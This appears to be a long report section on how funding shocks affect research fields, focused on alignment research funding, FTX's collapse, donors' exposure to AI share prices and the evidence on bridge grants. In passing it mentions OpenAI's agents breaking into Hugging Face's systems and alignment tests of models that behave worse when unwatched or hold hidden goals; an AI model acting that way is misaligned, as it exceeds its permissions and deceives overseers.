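Estimates based on deaths probably overstate the loss from each departure after a funding cut in one respect, because people who leave can still help their former colleagues. A postdoc who moves to a company when a grant ends can still answer the phone, and telephone calls were one of the ways laser builders learned. Former colleagues may even work together again when the money returns.

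The estimates may understate the damage when a funding shock removes a whole team at once. The life scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study still had jobs and could apply for grants. Companies that lost an inventor had other inventors to promote. When a whole lab closes, no one is left to teach the replacements, as NNSA discovered.

Another difference is that funding gaps push out mostly trainees and other junior staff, while the studies of deaths give most weight to established people. Inventors who lost a partner from a lower earnings group than their own showed no significant loss, although the estimates are imprecise. Junior departures could still do harm, because patents don't list everyone whose work an inventor relies on, and a technician may know best how the equipment behaves.

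The German dismissals are even less direct evidence, because they were permanent. Many of the scientists could also continue their research abroad, so the knowledge Germany lost wasn't necessarily lost to science.

Bankruptcies are a closer comparison, because they break up teams for financial reasons and leave the people alive and employable. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that after a bankruptcy, US inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents. But former teammates often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. The damage thus depended partly on whether another employer hired colleagues together, which is probably harder to arrange when a whole research system is short of money.

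### What alignment research could lose

Alignment research is mostly done on computers, so it probably loses less than a laser laboratory when a team dissolves. Its code, datasets, papers and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) survive. Anyone with permission can copy these files exactly, which is not possible with a laser, and a copied program usually works if the software around it is the same. The rest of this comparison is also inference, because the measurements come from factories, inventors and academic scientists in other fields.

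Judgement about experiments is harder to keep. Suppose a team tests whether a model behaves worse when the scenario suggests that no one is watching. The result may depend on the scenario's wording, which odd responses the team discarded as errors, and how many versions it tried first. The paper describes only the final version. If a new group runs the published code on a newer model and doesn't find the behaviour, it has to decide whether the behaviour has disappeared or the test no longer works. The Glasgow physicists faced a similar choice whenever they got a low reading, and it helped them to spend a week beside someone who knew how long to keep trying.

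Much of the equipment is also private. A group may have built its own system for running thousands of tests, or have a company's permission to study models that the public can't use. When the group closes, its accounts and permissions lapse, and the saved code may no longer run. Money can replace most of this fairly quickly, as it can physical capital. But if a developer has withdrawn a model, no outside group can repeat the old experiments on it at any price.

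Working relationships are probably the slowest to rebuild. Two researchers who have run several projects together know whose doubts to take seriously and how to divide the work. An outside group that tests a company's models also relies on trust with particular employees, who decide what to share and how much weight to give its warnings. A new organisation that signed the same agreement would still have to earn that trust. If Waldinger's result holds in this field, losing a few well-known researchers would also make recruiting harder.

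Some of this know-how would lose value even if the teams stayed together. AI developers replace their models often, and if alignment skills carry over only as well as experience in aircraft building does, only part of what a team learned from one generation will help with the next. Tricks for testing a particular model probably lose value fastest, while the habit of checking whether a striking result is an artefact should stay useful. This is a reason to put keeping skilled people ahead of preserving every detail of their work.

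AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could make more of this knowledge recoverable. An agent that runs experiments can record every command and failed attempt, including details that no human would bother to write down. Years later, someone could search that record to answer a question the original team never thought to ask. This would help most with concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. Agents could also rediscover knowledge that people didn't realize they had, because they can try hundreds of variations of an experiment and see which ones matter, whereas the Glasgow team once spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal, without success.

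This kind of search works best where success is easy to recognise, as when a laser lights up or a program passes its tests. It is much harder to confirm that a model has no hidden goals, and an agent that keeps changing an experiment until it finds something striking may well find something false. Someone still has to judge the result, and researchers who have always left the experiments to agents may have had little practice. In alignment research, people have an additional reason to keep that skill, because part of the field's purpose is to check whether AI systems can be trusted.

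To test how much agents help, a funder could give them the complete files from several finished projects and see how often they reproduce the main results and notice planted errors. It could then repeat the test with a former member of each team available to answer questions. Any improvement would be a rough measure of how much of the projects' know-how leaves with the teams rather than staying in the files.

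## How exposed is alignment research to a sudden loss of funding?

Alignment research suffered a severe funding shock when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its funding has since grown several times over, but much of the money now comes from people whose wealth depends on the price of AI companies. A fall in that price could therefore hit several funders at once.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

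FTX's philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting, the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year but did not disclose its endowment. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, an average of about $500,000 each.

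Between February and August, the new fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment research. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave about $73 million in the whole of 2022. At its February-to-August pace, the new fund would have given nearly as much in a year.

On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Howcroft (2023) found in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that some researchers at leading universities never received their promised money. One of them was Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge who had to drop out, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. He told Reuters that he had not at first realised the news about FTX would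 affect his own funding.

Other researchers had received their money and were trying to repay it before anyone could order them to. Prosecutors had accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. US bankruptcy law allows creditors to use a legal demand called a clawback to recover some payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, and older payments in some cases of fraud.

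The possibility of a clawback can shorten a group's runway. If half of a group's savings came from a bankrupt donor and the group sets that half aside in case of a claim, its runway is halved even if no claim ever comes. A group that has already spent the money on salaries is worse off, because it would have to repay the grant from other funds.

Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers the field lost, and no study has traced the fund's grantees as Tham and colleagues traced the staff of NIH labs. Reuters identified at least 20 university researchers with grants of more than $100,000 each. It found more than $13 million for university projects in total, about a tenth of what the fund had spent by June. Most of the rest presumably went to nonprofits, companies and individuals, and payments to them leave fewer public records than university grants do.

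It is also unclear how many people had left other jobs because the fund made alignment research look well funded. Those who did would have faced the same problem as scientists who trained during the doubling of the NIH budget and then found too few grants. Some grantees received emergency money from other funders, and the field kept growing. But that growth doesn't show that the people who lost their grants in 2022 stayed, because newcomers may have replaced them.

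### Funders that withdrew or closed

A funder can also withdraw while it still has plenty of money. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, stopped funding several areas, including research on digital sentience, many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. It also stopped funding organisations associated with the rationalist community, such as the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in alignment research.

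At the time, Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. If such an organisation loses its main funder, its runway in months is

savings / (monthly costs − remaining monthly income).

If an organisation lost its main funder but had $600,000 in savings, costs of $100,000 a month and $20,000 a month from other donors, it would last 7.5 months. In that time it would have to find a new funder, convince it and receive the money.

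Other donors may have replaced part of what Good Ventures withdrew, but they don't seem to have replaced all of it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety projects that barely qualify for Good Ventures funding. It attributes the difference to limits on what Good Ventures can fund well. If other donors had filled the gaps completely, the difference should have mostly disappeared. However, this is the funder's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how many researchers lost their jobs.

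LessWrong survived, and its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, now also runs Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the cost of projects and can rely on outside evaluators. Donors can join or leave at any time and don't have to commit money in advance. This probably attracts people who would hesitate to commit long term, but it also means they could all leave quickly in a bad year.

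The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026 and has a successor, served much smaller grantees. Its median grant was about $23,000, and many recipients were individuals who were learning the field, changing careers or working independently. In 2022 it gave about $5 million to AI safety. An orderly closure with a successor should do much less harm than a bankruptcy, but a gap of a few months between the two funds could still matter to someone living on a small grant. A count of lost jobs could also easily miss these people, because many never had an employer.

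The fund received about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher with one grant from each had two funders but still relied heavily on one donor.

### Who pays for alignment research in late 2026

Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. He expected the total to pass $1 billion a year soon. These figures cover grants and leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own researchers.

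Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes money from Good Ventures, is still the largest known grantmaker. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its grantees include Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving is also seeking founders to start new organisations through a call named *Project Tailwind*.

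Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook and from Asana, a software company, but he was also an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about that stake, which is now worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna moved it in early 2025 into a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit will still have less to give if Anthropic's value falls before it sells the shares. It is unclear how much of this money will go to alignment research.

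Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another long-standing funder of AI safety. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaking specialist Austin Chen writes that he suspects both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, but he gives no figures for either man's holdings.

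The OpenAI Foundation is easier to assess because its main asset, a 26% stake in OpenAI, is public knowledge. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion, but that figure looks out of date. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. One of the foundation's three initial programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks, while the others cover medicine and civil society. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

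Governments pay for some alignment research through university grants and through their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This money doesn't depend directly on share prices, but private donors sometimes provide part of it. In 2023 and 2024 the US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on AI safety, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. University groups also depend on ordinary computer science funding, which pays for students and postdocs who may work on alignment only part of the time.

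AI companies pay their own alignment teams from revenue and investors' money. A rough estimate for 2023 put the cost at four companies at $32 million a year, which must now be far too low. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as a public benefit. Company alignment teams could lose funding if their employer's income falls, its strategy changes, or it decides that their work no longer helps the business.

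### Anthropic's listing and correlated exposure

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each founder owned slightly more than 1.8% of the company. If that is still roughly true, the pledge covers

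7 × 1.8% × 80% = 10.1% of Anthropic,

or about $150 billion. It is not legally binding, and alignment research is only one of the causes it could support.

Staff have made pledges too. According to Olson, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, and the company gave three dollars for every dollar donated under a programme for early staff. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund is not primarily for alignment, and Anthropic's examples of its uses include helping workers who lose out because of AI.

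The wealth of all these donors depends on the same company. This is correlated exposure, in which several funders depend on one asset or decision and can therefore fail together. Suppose an organisation has five donors, each with a 10% chance of losing most of their wealth in the next two years. The chance that all five do so is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if the losses are independent, but one in ten if all five hold their wealth in the same shares. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in a different company, but a general fall in the value of AI companies would reduce it too.

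The Public Benefit Fund would make giving more procyclical. Subject to stockholder approval of the plan, Anthropic would start the fund with 5% of its shares and could add another 2%, at the board's discretion, each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. If the company were worth 100 units at the baseline, the fund's shares would be worth 5. If the board added 2% after the first 50% rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 150 units, or 10.5 units, so its value would more than double while the company's rose by half. Charities that plan around such growth could face severe shortfalls when it reverses.

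Donors can protect themselves by selling shares and holding safer assets, but founders and staff usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell freely. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's figures for prospective investors included a large non-cash charitable expense. This suggests that the company's gifts consist of shares, which are exposed to a crash until they are sold. A grantee that hires on the basis of a donor's promise is therefore at risk until the sale.

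AI-linked wealth can disappear quickly. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a hedge fund that collapsed in July 2026 and had to hand its portfolio to another investment firm. The fund is not known to donate to AI safety. Anthropic was worth more in November than in late May, when investors valued it at $965 billion. An investor can therefore lose most of a fortune in AI even in a year when the leading company's value rises.

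### Four ways the money could stop

A group that prepares for one kind of shock may not be ready for another, because the money that could replace its grant differs.

| Shock | Who is hit first | Most likely source of other money | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder withdraws | Groups that rely on it for most of their budget | Other donors, whose wealth is intact | Good Ventures in 2024 |
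| AI valuations crash | Grantees of all donors who still hold AI shares | Governments and donors with other wealth | FTX, on a smaller scale and with crypto wealth |
| A government stops paying | University groups and government institutes | Private donors | US grant disruption since 2025 |
| Paid grants are reclaimed | Groups that have already spent the money | Few donors, since a new gift may go to creditors | FTX clawbacks |

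These shocks can arrive together. Within days, the failure of FTX removed a major donor, made its promises worthless and exposed earlier grants to legal claims. A group with several funders could have replaced a lost grant and still faced a clawback on another.

Political decisions could also affect government and philanthropic funding at once. According to Olson, the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to the movement. Moskovitz is deeply involved in it and is also one of the biggest donors to the Democratic Party. A government hostile to this network could stop university grants and take action that lowers Anthropic's value. No such combined attack on alignment funding has happened.

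If a single funder withdraws while AI companies are hiring, its grantees can easily find well-paid jobs, and many may leave alignment research before other donors act. This is easier to fix with a quick grant than a loss of funding in a crash, when other donors have less money too. But the companies that might hire the researchers also have less money in a crash, so donors may have more time to make an offer.

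### What a crash could do to spending

An invented field that spends 100 units a year shows how much a crash could take away. Donors who hold AI shares supply 60 units and always give a fixed share of their wealth. Other funders supply the remaining 40. If *f* is the fall in the AI donors' wealth and *p* is the fraction of that fall that they pass on to their giving, the field is left with

100 − (60 × *f* × *p*).

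With all of their wealth in AI shares, an 80% fall in the shares makes *f* equal to 0.8. Giving a fixed share of wealth means that *p* is 1. Spending then falls to

100 − (60 × 0.8 × 1) = 52.

The figure of 60 is an assumption, because no public record shows how much alignment funding comes from AI shareholders. The result also depends heavily on the donors' other assets and on whether they are willing to spend a larger share of what remains.

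| What happens after an 80% fall in AI shares | From AI donors | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI donors' wealth is in AI, and giving follows wealth | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Half of their wealth is in AI, and giving follows wealth | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| All of it is in AI, but they pass on a quarter of the fall | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| As in the first row, and other funders cut by 10% | 12 | 36 | 48 |

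The last row is there because a crash might damage the wider economy. A commenter on Chen's questions reported that Anthropic employees seemed to expect an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy, but the commenter wasn't sure they were right. If they are, tax revenue and other donors' investments would also fall, and even funders without AI shares might have to cut funding.

In the stock-and-flow model at the start, a drop in funding from 100 units to 52 is much worse than the one-year stop described there. If each researcher costs one unit, 48 of 100 have to leave. If a third of them return when funding recovers, and training again adds five people a year, the field needs (48 − 16) / 5, or 6.4 years, to regain its size. This assumes that spending recovers after a year, and there is no reason to expect that after a crash.

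Chen asked people familiar with the field how likely it was that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies would fall by roughly 80% within two years. One of them reported that the AI model Claude had put the chance at 10%, and would personally have guessed higher if anything. This estimate is informal, so it is useful mainly for scale. A 10% chance of losing 48 units gives an expected loss of 4.8 units. A funder that planned around this average would think the risk small, but an organisation either would keep its funding or might lose about half of it.

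### Donors may have enough left

The assumption that donors give a fixed share of their wealth is probably wrong for today's budgets. A donor who spends 1% of a fortune each year can lose 80% of it and still spend the same amount by giving 5% of what remains, so whether the loss reduces their giving is partly their choice.

Moskovitz was worth about $12 billion in 2023. Open Philanthropy had given $73 million to AI safety the year before, about 0.6% of that fortune. Coefficient Giving spent more than $140 million on technical safety in 2025, which would be about 1.2% of the same fortune. If the fortune shrank to $2.4 billion, spending at the 2025 level would take nearly 6% of it a year. Moskovitz and his wife could afford that for some time, but they also fund global health, animal welfare and other causes, so alignment research would have to compete with those causes for the remaining money.

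A shortage of staff or good projects, rather than of money, has often limited spending on alignment research. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that the organisation had been short of people able to assess proposals. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. As it tripled its technical safety team, its grants grew almost as fast. If staff rather than money limited a funder's budget last year, a fall in its wealth would not necessarily reduce its budget next year.

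Anthropic's recent growth also suggests that most grants donors could afford in February 2026 would remain affordable after a crash. An 80% fall from the listing price would leave the company worth $300 billion, about a fifth less than the $380 billion at which investors valued it that February, nine months before the listing. The founders' pledge would still be worth about $30 billion, many times what funders now spend on AI safety in a year.

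The danger grows when donors expand their giving to match their new wealth. In the table below, AI donors have 6,000 units of wealth. They either keep giving 60 a year or raise that to 300, while other funders still give 40.

| | Without expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| AI donors' yearly giving | 60 | 300 |
| Total spending in the field | 100 | 340 |
| AI donors' wealth after an 80% fall | 1,200 | 1,200 |
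| Share of it needed to keep giving the same | 5% | 25% |
| Years until it runs out, without investment returns | 20 | 4 |

A donor might reasonably accept the first burden and refuse the second. If the donors cut their giving from 300 back to 60, the field would again have 100 units a year, as it did before the expansion. But it would have lost 71% of its budget, and people who had joined in the good years would have to compete for what remained. Something similar happened after the Future Fund closed, and after the NIH doubling, though NIH kept most of its increase.

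The expansion has started, and Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan. This projection covers all causes, and most of the money will probably go to fields other than AI safety. But even 5% of it would be $2 billion a year, several times what funders now give to AI safety. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' valuations. This concern applies more to organisations that have yet to hire their staff than to those already operating on grants they have received.

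### The cause of the crash matters

A crash may also change how much alignment research the world needs. One comment on Chen's article suggests that a loss of funding might be acceptable because money would be worth much less in a crash. Whether this is right depends on why AI companies lost their value.

If AI progress slowed and investors gave up hope of rapid growth, dangerous systems would probably arrive later. Alignment researchers would have more time, so each year of lost work would matter less, and funders would have more time to replace those who left. But progress could resume before the field had replaced them.

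A serious accident could cause the same fall in share prices but increase urgency. Governments and the public might demand more testing just as the donors who pay outside testers became poorer. Governments could provide new money, but approving it would take time, and researchers might face the same kind of budget delays that have disrupted American science.

Share prices could also fall while AI progress continued. Investors might decide that the companies had spent too much, or a cheaper competitor might take Anthropic's customers. Chen raises the possibility that a government could shut the company down in favour of a rival. In each case, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money that alignment research still needed. This would be worse for the field than a general slowdown, because AI would keep advancing while the donors who had gained most from it had less to give. Donors whose wealth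 is in a single company's shares are especially exposed to these risks.

AI companies might also make cuts in a crash, starting with long-term alignment work and keeping the safety work that customers or regulators require. But these cuts might come more slowly than the fall in a company's share price. Anthropic would keep the more than $80 billion it raised in its listing even if its shares lost most of their value, although a company that invests heavily in data centres can spend that much quickly. Anthropic's own researchers may therefore have more protection in the first months of a crash than nonprofit staff whose donors still hold shares.

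Layoffs at AI companies could help alignment groups that still had money. Engineers who were too expensive in a boom might become available, and some would bring experience in training large models, which outside groups lack. Researchers already at nonprofits would also get fewer tempting offers from elsewhere. But groups would need cash to hire the engineers, who would then need time to learn the work. Groups that had to lay off their own staff at the same time could hardly benefit.

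## Does bridge funding keep researchers, and what does it cost?

Bridge funding is the most direct response to a gap between grants. Schemes differ in who can apply, how soon the money comes and how long it lasts. Few of the people who run these schemes know whether they keep anyone in research who would otherwise have left. The best evidence comes from a programme that paid scientists $500 each after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

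### How the schemes work

NIH began a national bridge funding scheme, the R56 award, in fiscal year 2005. According to NIH's *Announcing the High Priority, Short-Term Project Award (R56)*, the award supports new and renewal R01 applications that fall just outside what an institute can afford. Investigators can't apply for it. Staff at each institute choose from R01 applications that reviewers have already assessed, which saves a round of paperwork. But a lab can't count on the money, and neither can a technician deciding whether to look for another job.

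An R56 can be as large as the amount reviewers recommended for the full grant, plus the university's indirect costs, according to University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *NIH High Priority, Short-Term Project Award (R56)*. It lasts one or two years, or until the investigator wins a regular grant. NHLBI, NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, funds one year. It joined the scheme partly to protect its earlier investments in good labs. In its 2009 procedure, NIAID, the allergy and infectious disease institute, expected recipients to resubmit their applications. Recipients don't count as existing grantees when they reapply. According to NIAID's *I received an R56-Bridge award*, they must submit either a revision of the rejected application or an entirely new one, not a renewal.

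Hospitals and universities usually offer less. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has a fund for investigators whose R01 applications narrowly miss funding. *Results of a portfolio approach to intramural research funding* (Swaminathan, David and colleagues, 2020) reports that the fund made 93 awards of about $50,000 each from 142 applications between 2010 and 2017. Each award equals roughly three months' spending for the median single-grant lab that Tham and colleagues studied.

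Some schemes split the cost and the risk. The Society for Pediatric Research offers $40,000 to physician-scientists who are trying to win certain NIH career awards, and their institution must match it. The society pays half in the first year, and pays the rest a year later only if NIH still hasn't funded the person. It takes applications in two windows a year, only from people who already have NIH's written review. Someone whose salary runs out in mid-March 2026, two weeks after the first window closes, has to wait until July to apply.

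### Why recipients' later success proves little

Among the new NIH investigators whom Haggerty and Fenton followed, 65% of those who kept applying eventually won another major grant. A bridge scheme could therefore look successful because two-thirds of its recipients later won a major grant, even if its funding made no difference to any of them.

Comparing recipients with rejected applicants is only a little better. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* evaluates a Harvard career-development award rather than bridge funding, but evaluations of bridge schemes would face the same difficulty. Of 65 recipients, 72% later won NIH money, compared with 58% of 180 unsuccessful applicants. The selection panel had presumably picked the more promising people, who might have done better even without the award. The comparison also left out everyone who had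 given up clinical and translational research, so it could not show whether the award had kept people in the field.

At Brigham, executives and potential donors wanted to know what the hospital's grants had achieved. Swaminathan and colleagues could not tell them, because recipients had supplied too little reliable data and a few extreme cases distorted the averages.

A fair test needs two groups of people who differ only in whether they got the money. A funder that cannot afford to help every eligible applicant could create such groups by choosing recipients at random. In 1993, a hastily written eligibility rule accidentally created groups that were nearly this comparable.

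### Five hundred dollars for Soviet scientists

Public funding for science in the former Soviet Union almost disappeared after 1991. Some scientists earned $7 a month, and others went unpaid. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support them through a new International Science Foundation.

The foundation's first programme paid $500 to basic scientists who had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988. Applicants had to certify that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had not worked abroad for more than three months that year, and would spend most of 1993 on research. Anyone who met these conditions got the money automatically, and nobody checked what they did with it. The foundation paid out four months after announcing the programme.

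*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) used the publication rule to measure how the money affected more than 28,000 recipients. The estimates below come from a working-paper draft of the study (Ganguli 2011), which describes the method in detail. The published estimates may differ somewhat.

Ganguli compared scientists by the date of their earliest relevant paper rather than by their number of papers, because scientists with three papers are probably more productive than those with two. Suppose two similar physicists each published two papers in 1992, but one qualified for a grant because she had also published a paper in 1988, while the other did not because her earlier paper came out in 1987. Any later difference across many such pairs is probably due to the grant.

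This is a regression discontinuity design, the method that Wang and colleagues used for NIH applicants, but here the cut-off did not settle who got the money. Many eligible scientists never applied, and imperfect records made some people appear to have received a grant without qualifying. Just above the cut-off, 26% had a grant, compared with 11% just below it. The difference in outcomes therefore has to be scaled up:

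effect of the grant = difference in outcome / difference in the share with a grant.

Ganguli counted scientists as staying in science if they published at least one paper between 1998 and 2002. By that definition, 55.4% of those just above the eligibility cut-off stayed, compared with 49.5% of those just below it. Eligibility raised the share with a grant by 14.8 percentage points, so dividing the 5.9-point gap by 0.148 gives an effect of about 40 percentage points for receiving a grant. Ganguli's full model, which also uses scientists further from the cut-off, gives almost the same estimate.

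| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of the $500 grant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Still in science, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points | 11 |
| Still in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 |

The grant roughly doubled publications in the first four years. From 1994 to 2002, it led to about 4.8 extra papers per recipient, at a cost of about $100 per paper. Its effect on staying in science is much less certain. With a standard error of 17 points, anything from about 7 to 74 points is plausible, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation uses only nine groups of scientists, one for each year from 1983 to 1991. Oddly, the effect on staying appears only after 1997, perhaps because people who had quit were still publishing finished work in the first few years. The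 2017 article does confirm the main conclusions that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off, kept people in science and had lasting effects.

Such a small sum could matter because it was about a year's salary. A funder copying the programme in a rich country today would need to pay a year's salary too. Recipients also had few other ways to stay in research. In Moscow, which had more jobs and more foreign donors, the draft reports no effect on staying in science from 1998 to 2002. Elsewhere the estimate was 62 points, though with a standard error of 29. This fits Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for the small effect of NIH grants, which was that unsuccessful American applicants could find other money.

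The foundation also gave the highest-scoring scientists $1,000 to share among their teams. These scientists published about 8% more than similar scientists who didn't get this money, but they became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate, perhaps because staying productive made them attractive to foreign employers.

### How quickly relief came, and how far it went

After the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, researchers counting on its grants needed money within weeks. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered them bridge grants of less than $10,000. The application took under ten minutes, and Nonlinear promised to reply as soon as it could. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, each grant would cover one person for less than a month. The average Future Fund grant or investment had been about $500,000.

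Larger grants took longer to arrive. The National Science Foundation's AI safety programme offered up to $800,000 per grant, but its first application deadline was in late May 2023, more than six months after the bankruptcy. A researcher with three months of funding left could get a small grant in time, but would have run out of money before that deadline.

The relief effort for Ukrainian scientists after the Russian invasion was slower to build but lasted longer. The Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics and basic science, asked Ukrainian research leaders for applications and accepted every one, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Top Science Funder Wants to Keep Ukraine's Scientists at the Blackboard*. The grants in early 2023 ran for 12 months, and the foundation said it would keep supporting scientists until the war ended and beyond. By 2025, more than 430 researchers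 and graduate students were receiving monthly stipends to continue working in Ukraine, according to the foundation's *Support for Ukrainian Scientists Keeps Research and Collaboration Alive* (2025).

*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) calls such grants an effective and cheap way to keep academics in science, and warns that layoffs often lead to irreversible career changes. But it cites an official estimate of 60,000 researchers and support staff in Ukraine before the invasion, so the stipends reach fewer than 1% of that number. Soros's $500 grants reached more than 26,000 people and cost about $13 million. His foundation later planned to spend $45 million to $50 million on about 900 research proposals chosen by competition, according to Webb in The Scientist.

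American universities have had to provide much of their own relief since 2025, and their means vary widely. Granted AI, a company that sells software to grant applicants, reports that Johns Hopkins is using its $13.2 billion endowment for bridge funding, while some regional public universities have no emergency fund. In November 2026, labs were still looking for new ways to keep working, according to AAMC's *Lost faith, new hope*.

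Universities cannot bridge a whole research system with their own money. According to figures cited by Swaminathan and colleagues, academic medical centres spent about 50 cents of their own for every dollar of outside research money, and about 5 cents of that went to investigators as bridge funding or internal grants. If all outside grants stopped at once, a year's worth of this bridge and internal grant money would replace them for about 18 days. Even in ordinary years it doesn't seem to be enough. Tham and colleagues concluded that universities and investigators cannot effectively bridge even gaps of one to three months.

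### The cost of preventing one departure

If a bridge costs *C* per person and lowers the chance that a person leaves by *d*, then

cost per departure prevented = *C* / *d*.

Suppose a three-month bridge costs $30,000 a person. In labs with a single grant, a late renewal raised the share of people without US earnings by 3 percentage points. If the bridge prevents that whole increase, supporting 100 people costs $3 million and keeps three who would otherwise have left, or $1 million for each person kept. If a third would otherwise have left and the bridge keeps them all, the cost falls to $90,000 for each person kept.

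| Who gets the three-month bridge | Departures prevented per 100 people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a single-grant lab with a late renewal | 3 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the postdocs and graduate students in those labs | 6.1 | $490,000 |
| People of whom a third would otherwise leave | 33 | $90,000 |
| The same people, if new money arrives in time for only half | 17 | $180,000 |

Except for the last row, the table assumes that new money always arrives before the bridge ends. It also assumes that the bridge doesn't replace money a university would have spent anyway. Both assumptions make bridging look cheaper than it is.

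Other simplifications make bridge funding look more expensive. The 3-point estimate counts only people who stopped earning in the United States, so it misses researchers who left the field for other US jobs, such as at a bank. The price of $30,000 may also be too high for an academic lab. The median single-grant lab spent $13,900 a month on pay, or $41,700 over three months. Such labs averaged about seven people, many of them presumably part-time or partly paid from elsewhere. A 3-point effect on seven people prevents 0.21 departures, so each departure prevented costs about $200,000. This calculation mixes a median with an average, but it shows that the cost depends heavily on whose salaries the bridge pays.

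Besides preventing departures, a bridge pays for three months of research that would otherwise stop or slow down. If that work is worth $24,000 to the funder, only $6,000 of the $30,000 is the cost of keeping people, and the cost per departure prevented falls from $1 million to $200,000. The bridge may also keep together a team that would otherwise have split up, even if all its members had found other research jobs.

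As a rough comparison, a year's pay raised Soviet scientists' chance of staying by about 41 percentage points, so each additional scientist kept cost about 2.4 years' pay. A three-month bridge of $30,000 implies a rate of $120,000 a year, which would make that about $290,000. The Soviet scientists were in a far deeper crisis, so bridge funding during an ordinary gap would probably keep fewer researchers per dollar.

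Whether such prices are worth paying depends on the cost of replacing the researcher. If a field would lose $500,000 in training and missed work when a researcher leaves, a $30,000 bridge breaks even if it lowers the chance of leaving by 6 percentage points. By that standard, bridging trainees roughly breaks even, but bridging every member of a lab is too expensive unless the research itself has value.

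### Whom to bridge

By the same arithmetic, bridge funding is best spent on people who are likely to leave without help, likely to have new money soon, and hard to replace. Tham and colleagues found no effect of late renewals on the employment of faculty or of people in labs with several R01s. In an ordinary year, then, paying a professor's own salary or supporting a lab that has a second large grant will prevent few departures. Bridge funding should go to junior people in labs with a single grant. It is safer for the award to name the people it must pay, because an investigator under pressure may spend the money on something else. In a system-wide freeze, labs with several grants may need help too.

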